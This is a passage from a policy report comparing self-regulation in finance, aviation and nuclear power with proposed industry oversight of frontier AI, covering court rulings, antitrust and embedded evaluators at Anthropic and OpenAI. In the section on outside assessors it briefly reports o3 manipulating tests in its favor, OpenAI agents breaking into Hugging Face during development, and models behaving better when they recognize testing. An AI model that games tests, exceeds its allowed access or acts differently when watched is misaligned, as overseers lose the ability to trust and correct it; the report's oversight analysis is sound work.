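The SEC's own record on Stanford was at least as bad. Its examiners visited in 1997, 1998, 2002 and 2004, and concluded each time that the certificates were probably fraudulent. But the enforcement staff made no meaningful effort to investigate until late 2005, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2010). Kotz, then the SEC's inspector general, found that senior officials in Fort Worth discouraged complicated cases because they thought they were being judged on how many cases they brought. A former head of enforcement there, who had helped to block several investigations, later tried three times to represent Stanford and briefly did so.

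The two regulators also passed the case back and forth. In October 2003 the NASD forwarded to the SEC an insider's letter describing a "massive Ponzi scheme", and the SEC decided not to open an inquiry. Less than two years later, the SEC's office sent its own warning to the NASD. Having two regulators may be safer than having one, but each can treat a referral to the other as the end of its responsibility.

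FINRA had a better excuse for missing Bernard Madoff's fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no power to regulate. He concealed that business from the examiners who inspected his brokerage. Bowsher and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had tipped FINRA off, but they did find that examiners had seen large, regular payments to a related firm that recruited investors and hadn't pursued them.

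FINRA's examiners also relied almost entirely on what firms told them. Under a contract with the SEC, FINRA ran the database in which Madoff's firm had registered as an investment adviser in 2006, but its examiners couldn't look at the entries directly.

The SEC regulated investment advisers and received detailed complaints about Madoff over 16 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized* reported that the agency's three examinations and two investigations all missed the fraud. Examiners never checked the trades on clients' statements against an independent source. A later review for the SEC (2009) repeated parts of the examinations and concluded that this check would probably have shown that the trades were fictitious.

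The Madoff and Stanford cases are therefore weak evidence against private regulators in particular. The Nasdaq case is stronger evidence against self-regulation, because the people who profited from the wide spreads sat on the committees that could have investigated them.

### FINRA today

FINRA is well funded. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) plans for $1.22 billion in operating expenses and 3,812 employees, down from 4,382 in 2025. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered individuals, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

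FINRA penalizes far fewer of them than it used to. The table compares its 2025 figures with the yearly averages that Bowsher and colleagues gave for FINRA and its predecessors.

| Penalty | Yearly average, 2004–2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 21 | 1 |
| People barred | 433 | 187 |
| People suspended | 396 | 235 |
| Fines | $97.4 million | $74.2 million |

A $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities makes up about a third of the 2025 total. Disciplinary cases have also fallen, from more than 1,300 in 2015 to 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). A lawyer who worked on that count attributes the decline partly to a strong stock market, a shrinking industry, and FINRA's efforts to settle problems with firms before they become cases.

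The industry has about a third fewer firms than in 2008, too small a decline to explain the drop from 21 expulsions a year to one. But there may have been more misconduct to punish in the earlier period. Penalty counts alone can't show whether brokers are behaving better or FINRA has become more lenient.

FINRA keeps the fines it collects, which might tempt it to impose too many. To avoid this, it budgets as if it will collect none, as its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* explains. It also returned $150 million in surplus fees to its members in two rebates, in 2025 and March 2026, about twice what it fined them in 2025. The surplus came largely from heavy trading and high industry revenues, so it isn't a sign of leniency, but it does mean that FINRA could have afforded to keep the staff it was cutting.

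Supporters of a similar body for AI tend to cite the overall success of American finance. Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, argues in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* that US capital markets have flourished under self-regulation while Europe's have struggled under government mandates. But the two economies differ in many other ways, and the SEC has overseen American brokers since the 1930s.

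### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The FAA delegates even more directly, by letting a manufacturer's employees do some of its certification work. Congress requires this program. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 of its employees had FAA authority to confirm that designs and tests met federal rules. Boeing paid them, and they worked alongside the engineers whose designs they were checking. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people.

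The MAX's new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Bad sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed within 13 minutes of takeoff, killing 189 and 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

Many of the delegated employees felt pressure from the company. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the Democratic majority's staff, cites a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the delegated employees who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries had already reported signs of such pressure in 2019.

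Some of the delegated employees also knew things that the FAA didn't. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four. Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA about this, and didn't. The committee called that "inconceivable and inexcusable", Business Jet Traveler reported. In 2016 a delegated employee raised safety concerns inside the company, but Boeing didn't change the design enough, and the employee didn't tell the FAA about the concerns.

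The FAA wasn't a reliable safeguard either. Its managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

Inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was basically sound and needed improvement, not replacement. The House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said of the MAX that "it was compliant and not safe". If so, government engineers who applied the same rules might have approved it too, though they would have had less reason to keep quiet about the ten-second test.

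### What has changed since the crashes

A law passed in December 2020 lets the FAA approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act for it, gives them a right to contact the agency directly, and makes it illegal for their employers to interfere with them. It also requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX.

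Pressure on the delegated employees continued. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The FAA investigated Boeing's factories and in September 2025 proposed $3.1 million in fines. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated employee to sign off on a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the delegated employee had found that the plane didn't comply with the standards.

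That same month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates, in alternating weeks with the agency. The agency said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. That may well be a better use of their time, but it again makes safety depend partly on employees who can say no to their employer. One of them apparently did say no in the 2025 case, which is mildly encouraging.

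### How AI compares

The three industries differ in ways that seem to have affected how well private oversight worked. Frontier AI has few of nuclear power's advantages.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Stockbroking | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one firm's failure hurt the others? | Yes, badly | Somewhat, if investors lose trust | Less, since airlines can buy from a rival | Probably, but rivals may also gain customers |
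| Can an agency stop a firm? | NRC can close a plant | SEC can go to court or suspend a firm | FAA can ground a plane | No US agency has clear power to block a model |
| Are there settled measurements? | Many | Many, if someone verifies the records | Many, fewer for new software | Few |
| Do firms compete? | Little in the 1980s | Yes, but dealers limited it | Intensely, with one main rival | Intensely |

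Most utilities in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so they could lend engineers to inspect one another's plants without helping a competitor. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers watch it train a model might give away its most valuable secrets. While designing the MAX, Boeing was under heavy pressure to match a new Airbus plane, and AI developers often face similar pressure from their competitors.

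But less rivalry can do harm. Customers paid too much on Nasdaq because dealers had stopped competing on price. If AI developers became friendly enough to inspect one another candidly, they might also find it easier to agree on weak standards, which is roughly what critics of SAFA, the planned industry body, fear.

A shared fear of disaster helps only if companies believe that a disaster at one of them would harm the rest. A model that helped someone cause a pandemic would probably lead to restrictions on every developer. A smaller failure, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, might just send the customer to a competitor. Developers therefore have more reason to police one another over catastrophic risks than over ordinary ones. But they have no equivalent of a shutdown count for catastrophic risks, so they could honestly disagree about which company is the most dangerous.

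The most serious difference is that SAFA, as planned, would have no government regulator to back it up. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for more than two years, but the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to. The NASD reformed its board under pressure from the SEC. SAFA could tell a chief executive that a model was unsafe, but if the executive reacted as Philadelphia Electric's did, SAFA could not turn to anyone with clear power to stop the release.

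People other than formal inspectors also exposed several of these problems. Visiting engineers reported the sleeping operators, academics drew attention to the Nasdaq spreads, and an insider warned about Stanford years before regulators acted. The engineers got results quickly because they could reach an agency that was able and willing to act, while Stanford's insider reached two regulators that weren't willing. An AI law that protected whistleblowers would probably do more good if it also named an official who had to respond to them.

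Three cases can't establish which of these conditions matters most. Nuclear power had shared risk, a strong agency, good measurements and little rivalry, so its better record could be due to any of them. The cases are also weak evidence of how often private oversight fails, because they leave out private regulators that quietly prevented trouble as well as those that collapsed or never got started. There is also no way to test whether reactors in the 1980s would have been just as safe with a larger NRC and no INPO.

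## Court rulings and other tests of accountability

Congress can impose some of an agency's legal duties on a private regulator, usually by having an agency supervise it. Courts limit how much power the private body can hold without that supervision. A body that companies set up on their own avoids those limits, but antitrust law applies to it in full.

### Which of an agency's duties carry over

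The table compares FINRA with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority and with SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The racing authority is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces doping and track-safety rules for American thoroughbred racing. A 2020 law gave it that job under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervision.

| Duty of an agency | FINRA | Racing authority | SAFA, as planned |
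|---|---|---|---|
| Take public comments on new rules | Yes, the SEC publishes its proposals | Yes, the FTC publishes its proposals | None announced |
| Defend its penalties before a court | Yes, after an appeal to the SEC | Yes, after an appeal to the FTC | Only in ordinary lawsuits |
| Release records on request | No | No | No |
| Respect constitutional rights | Mostly not, but a statute requires fair hearings | Unsettled, but its procedures must afford due process | No |
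| Answer to leaders the president can dismiss | Indirectly, through the SEC | Indirectly, through the FTC | No |
| Ask Congress for its budget | No, industry pays | No, industry pays | No |

Nearly every "yes" depends on the supervising agency. For example, people harmed by a FINRA rule can challenge the SEC's approval of it in court.

Constitutional rights are harder to enforce this way. NCLA, a legal group that opposes FINRA's powers, complains that courts treat FINRA as private when someone claims a constitutional right against it, but as governmental, and therefore immune, when someone sues it for damages. A firm that FINRA wrongly punished could get the penalty reversed but probably couldn't get compensation. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must go before a jury to fine someone for fraud, but Ryan (2026) lists jury trials among the unsettled constitutional questions about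 FINRA and the racing authority.

One defense of FINRA is that its members agreed to its rules. *Between Contract and Command* (2026) argues that critics wrongly treat bodies like FINRA as public agencies and overlook their basis in contract. That argument was stronger before 1983, when, as the Washington Examiner notes, Congress began generally requiring brokers to join a self-regulatory organization. Brokers who reject the contract now generally can't work as brokers. Similarly, an AI developer's consent would matter if the scheme were voluntary, but very little if the developer couldn't sell its model without joining.

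The available remedies mostly help regulated companies. In September 2026 Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, wrote to the FTC asking it to review the racing authority's governance, transparency and technology controls (Tupikova, 2026, *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*). A member of the public could write a similar letter but would usually have no right to sue.

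### Two coal laws

The private non-delegation doctrine, which limits how much government power Congress can hand to private bodies, comes largely from two disputes about coal. A 1935 law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree with representatives of more than half the miners on maximum working hours. Their agreement would bind every other producer. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down the arrangement. It objected to giving such power to "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors.

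Congress soon passed a new law. Coal producers were just as self-interested as before, but now their boards could propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) explains that the Court stressed that the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and that the commission set the prices.

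Courts then made little use of the private nondelegation doctrine for decades. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), described it as "dead to both academia and the courts" until a recent challenge to FINRA. Some scholars doubt that it exists as a separate rule. An article on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that the Constitution contains several limits on delegation and that none of them bars delegating to a private body simply because it is private. But several appeals courts now apply the doctrine, so anyone designing an AI regulator has to plan for it.

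### The fight over horse racing

Under the original 2020 law, the FTC had to approve any rule from the racing authority that was consistent with the law, even if the FTC thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's view. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this arrangement put the private body above the agency. Within two months Congress gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or change the authority's rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA.

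All three appeals courts that have considered the question agree that this fixed the problem with rulemaking, but they disagree about enforcement. The authority can investigate people, demand their records, search their stables, fine them and sue them. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but the law doesn't require its permission for any of the earlier steps.

In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, decided on June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's enforcement powers (Duncan, 2026). Judge Duncan's opinion compares the authority to a car club that stops speeding drivers and issues tickets. The club would still be enforcing the law even if the mayor could later cancel a ticket. By June 2026 the authority had listed more than 3,300 rulings. In one case, its investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance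 banned two weeks earlier. The authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and barred them from practice for 14 months, although it accepted that the buckets had been forgotten. An FTC judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it further.

The Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky and Ohio, upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can write rules limiting the authority's searches and subpoenas, and can reconsider any penalty from scratch. According to TDN's *Sixth Circuit Affirms HISA's Constitutionality A Second Time*, the court approvingly called the events leading to the amended law a "productive dialogue". Duncan replied that the FTC can't use a rule to take back powers that Congress gave to someone else.

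The Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth in 2024, but the Supreme Court later told both courts and the Fifth Circuit to reconsider. The Eighth had not ruled again by late June 2026 (D'Angelo, 2026, *HISA Federal Litigation Update*). In August the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement by hearing the Fifth Circuit case. Until the Court settles it, a developer unhappy with a new AI regulator would have good reason to sue in Texas.

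### FINRA and the phone subsidy

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* raised a similar question about expulsion. FINRA wanted to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through an expedited process, and the SEC would have reviewed the merits only after the firm was out of business. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel Alpine before that review. The headline of Libertarian Guide's *DC Circuit Finds Some FINRA Authority Violates Private Nondelegation Doctrine* overstates the ruling, because the court decided only whether to block the expulsion while the case continued. The ruling also didn't affect most of FINRA's work, and FINRA now expels very few firms.

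The Supreme Court considered a private body with much less power in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service in poor and rural areas. A private company makes the financial projections that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to set those payments. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company made no policy and the FCC could review and revise the projections before they took effect.

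| Ruling | What the private body did | When an official could stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carter Coal* (1936) | Set hours for competitors | Never | Struck down |
| *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940) | Proposed prices | Before they took effect | Upheld |
| Fifth Circuit on racing (2022) | Wrote rules | Before they took effect, but not for policy reasons | Struck down |
| *Alpine* (2024) | Tried to expel a firm | After expulsion | Probably unlawful |
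| *Consumers' Research* (2025) | Made projections | Before they took effect | Upheld |
| Sixth Circuit on racing (2025) | Investigated and penalized people | Mostly afterwards | Upheld |
| Fifth Circuit on racing (2026) | Investigated and penalized people | Mostly afterwards | Struck down |

A simple test predicts all of these results except the Sixth Circuit's. The test is whether a public official could reject the private body's decision, for any good reason, before it took effect. A scheme that passes should be fairly safe in any court, but one that relies on review afterwards is legally risky, at least if the private body can search, punish or exclude companies.

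### What the test costs in speed

Suppose a private body takes 30 days to test a model and concludes that it is too dangerous to release. A federal agency then takes 45 days to review the decision. Whether the developer can release the model during those 45 days matters more than the length of the whole process.

If the developer has to wait, the private body's decision takes effect before any official has approved it, which is close to what the D.C. Circuit objected to in *Alpine*. If the developer can go ahead, millions of people might use the model for six weeks before the agency decides whether to withdraw it. Withdrawal would be impossible if the developer had published the model's weights, because anyone could download and run it.

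The best solution is probably for a government official to order a short hold as soon as the private body raises an alarm, and for the full review to come afterwards. A two-week hold that needs an official's signature could start within a day. But the official would need enough technical help to tell a serious finding from a weak one, or the signature would be a formality.

Updates to the tests could take effect faster. In *Consumers' Research*, the projections took effect automatically if the FCC did nothing for 14 days. An AI body that revised its tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, could accept a similar delay. The comparison is limited, though, because deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much is a policy decision, unlike calculating a projection.

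Review after the fact works better for some decisions than for others. The Department of Justice gives the example of a racing rule that limits how often a jockey may strike a horse. If the authority penalizes a jockey based on a video, the FTC can watch the same video and reach its own conclusion. An AI agency could similarly rerun an automated test. But it couldn't undo a search, because private inspectors would already have read the developer's training records by the time a court ruled the search improper.

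### Would a FINRA for AI be lawful?

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, wrote both a paper on this question and the Cato Institute essay that recommends leaving coercive decisions to agencies. The paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, begins with the case for delegation, making the usual points about expertise and speed and adding that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier finds this argument serious but incomplete, because self-regulation has a history of recurring failures and constitutional barriers.

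The Fifth Circuit's 2026 ruling makes one of those barriers clearer. Duncan distinguishes FINRA from the racing authority by listing what the SEC can do. It can investigate brokers and take them to court itself, revoke FINRA's power to enforce the rules, and remove FINRA's directors for cause. The FTC can do none of these things to the racing authority or in its place. (The court expressly declined to say whether FINRA is constitutional.)

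A FINRA for AI would need an agency above it as powerful as the SEC, and no federal agency now has clear power to block a frontier model. Congress would therefore have to create much of the public regulator that the private one was meant to replace. The agency could have a smaller staff than if it did all the testing itself, but it would need about the same legal powers.

Schemes that delegate less face less legal risk. Under the Great American AI Act draft, only officials could punish anyone, so a court would probably see the private verifiers as advisers. Hassabis's proposal would be safe in its voluntary stage, but much riskier if failing a test were enough to keep a model off the US market. The federal doctrine doesn't directly restrict what state legislatures delegate. Some states have their own versions, but the Illinois and California laws leave enforcement to officials.

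*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes splitting the testing of AI models among several private bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would decide which models are covered and set minimum requirements for the evaluators. Each agency would supervise tests in a field it already knows.

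This would make supervision more realistic, but a general-purpose model would have to satisfy several bodies. If each of three bodies had a 10% chance of missing its deadline, independently of the others, the chance of at least one delay would be 27%. Frazier suggests that models with minor faults could receive provisional certificates while developers fix the faults, which would limit the delays. Frazier's plan also doesn't clearly assign any body to handle the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, which no existing agency regulates.

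### Who appoints the board

Some lawyers think FINRA is unconstitutional even if it is closely supervised. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, and the Senate must confirm the most senior ones. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA enforces federal law without any properly appointed officers, so a version for AI would be unconstitutional too. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, likewise argues that directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers.

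The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in the case of the racing authority. It applied a 1995 Supreme Court ruling on Amtrak, the passenger railroad. Under that ruling, a corporation is part of the government if a special law created it to pursue government objectives and the government has permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The racing authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the 2020 law passed, and it picks its own board.

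An AI regulator whose board the president appointed would probably count as part of the government, and the president could probably dismiss the board's members. One that chose its own directors would count as private, and no president could dismiss them directly. Congress might prefer a private regulator because it looks more independent, but the public would have less say over who runs it.

### Antitrust and shutting out rivals

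SAFA would have no government power, so the private non-delegation doctrine wouldn't apply to it. But its three founders compete with one another, and antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors even when they have good motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this as a reason for suppressing competition.

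State regulators are usually exempt from antitrust law, but in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people in the business it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. Practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental licensing board. After other businesses began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. Under the ruling, the supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them, and having that power without ever using it isn't enough.

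California's commission on AI standards would probably have little trouble with this rule, since only two of its seven members come from businesses that develop or deploy AI. A federal body would need a different exemption. Courts sometimes infer one from a statute if an agency closely supervises the conduct. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had, without giving a reason, made its members cut their private telephone lines to two Texas brokerage firms. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's action.

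Companies have also abused private safety standards. In the early 1980s the National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic pipes around wiring in its electrical code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 to 390. The association's code had no legal force of its own, but many governments adopted it as law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a steel company could be liable to a maker of plastic pipe.

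SAFA's founders could exclude rivals more subtly. They might require every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release, which nobody who publishes a model's weights can do. Such a rule has a decent safety argument behind it for extremely dangerous models, but if it also covered much weaker ones, it would mostly protect the founders from competition from free models. The cost of testing could have a similar effect. A $10 million assessment would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million.

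Safety standards can still be legal. Courts generally weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a 2004 law reduces the damages that some standards bodies face if their process is open and balanced. SAFA would therefore have a stronger legal position if it admitted rivals, published its reasons and let someone else decide which models it covers. On coverage, the Washington Examiner says that members of any self-regulatory body for AI "shouldn't control the perimeter".

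Giving an agency the power to overrule SAFA would further reduce the antitrust risk, but SAFA's founders would have to accept slower decisions, much as they would if they wanted government power.

### The president and the backstop

The democratic objection to private regulators is especially strong for SAFA, because nobody outside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a vote over it. An agency's leaders answer to an elected president, and *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the president's control over them. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

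Courts require a government agency to have the final say over a private board with legal power, and critics of presidential control see that as the problem. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, responds that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and that any new AI regulator would too. The same applies to the SEC or whichever agency supervised a FINRA for AI. The president couldn't dismiss the private board but could tell the agency to reject its rules, so the board can only be partly insulated from politics.

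Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the model of international accounting standards. The profession set up a standards committee in 1973, which Gadinis calls "a club" for its first 25 years or so. A 2001 reform separated its board from the industry that paid for it. Board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

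This is an attractive design for writing AI standards, but its history shows that government pressure mattered more than Gadinis's headline suggests. The club reformed because the SEC would not recognize its rules unless it did. And its standards bind companies only where governments adopt them. An AI standards board would also need some government to insist on its independence, and a separate way to deal with a developer that ignored it.

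Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, warns that flaws in companies' self-regulation don't prove government would do better, since government may lack expertise or respond too slowly. The warning applies equally to people who recommend a private body by comparing a real agency's flaws with an ideal version of the alternative. Zhang adds that self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement. That makes it poorly suited to hidden dangers, such as a model's ability to design a pathogen.

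A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows why developers might fear a politically directed regulator. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

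An official who could also block Anthropic's next model would have had more leverage in that dispute. But a private regulator wouldn't have prevented the dispute, because the government was acting as a customer, not a safety regulator. Anthropic could challenge both designations in court, and judges ruled within months. But a small developer that SAFA treated unfairly might have to bring an antitrust suit, which can easily take years.

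### What the public wants

An essay in Lawfare that recommends self-regulatory organizations for AI reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. The figure matches a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults from April and May 2025. Asked to choose, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

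That question doesn't mention private regulators, so it isn't evidence for or against them. Gallup also asked who should make the rules and let people choose more than one answer. Of those surveyed, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together on shared rules, and only 16% wanted each company to write its own. On safety testing, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government, and 37% the companies themselves.

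Low trust in both government and companies may explain the appeal of independent experts. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The Pew and Gallup surveys are both older than the proposals of 2026, and Gallup didn't say who would pay the independent experts when it asked about testing. People might answer differently if they knew that the developer would choose and pay them under most of the current schemes.

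## What outside assessors of AI companies have done

Private evaluators and government institutes have tested frontier models, usually with the developer's permission. The closest inspections began only in August 2026, when staff of the nonprofit METR started examining Anthropic's internal records. Outside evaluators who have continuing access inside an AI company are called embedded assessors. Their access is close to an employee's, though how close varies a lot.

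### Testing from the outside

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said the testers of o3, a model it released in 2025, included the American and British government institutes, METR, and Apollo Research, a private group that studies whether models deceive their developers. METR had little time to test o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favor. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

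More time would have solved only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model that employees use. And a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught the break-in.

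For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a month. This let one evaluator examine four competitors in the same period, which the later arrangements don't do. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

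### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started doing this with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

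The new terms are better than METR's old ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had written under the old terms. Those terms let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review.

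METR took no payment from Anthropic for its main assessment there, though it used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, METR therefore wouldn't lose a fee by writing a harsh report. But it could still lose its access, which an evaluator of frontier models needs almost as much as money.

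*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR is too close to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. That may be true, but the people who understand frontier models mostly know one another, so a strict rule might leave very few qualified assessors. The more serious objection is that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

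Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays as an ordinary client. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so a very negative report could hurt that business.

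### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI named its four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes what happens inside them). Apollo and Transluce have described their agreements in enough detail to compare them with METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
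|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public material |
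| What the assessor can say about redactions | Whether they affected important findings | How they affected its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Needs proof or OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees say | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff that Transluce sends.

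Critics object most to the limits on talking with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk with employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which would probably deter employees from sharing anything embarrassing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

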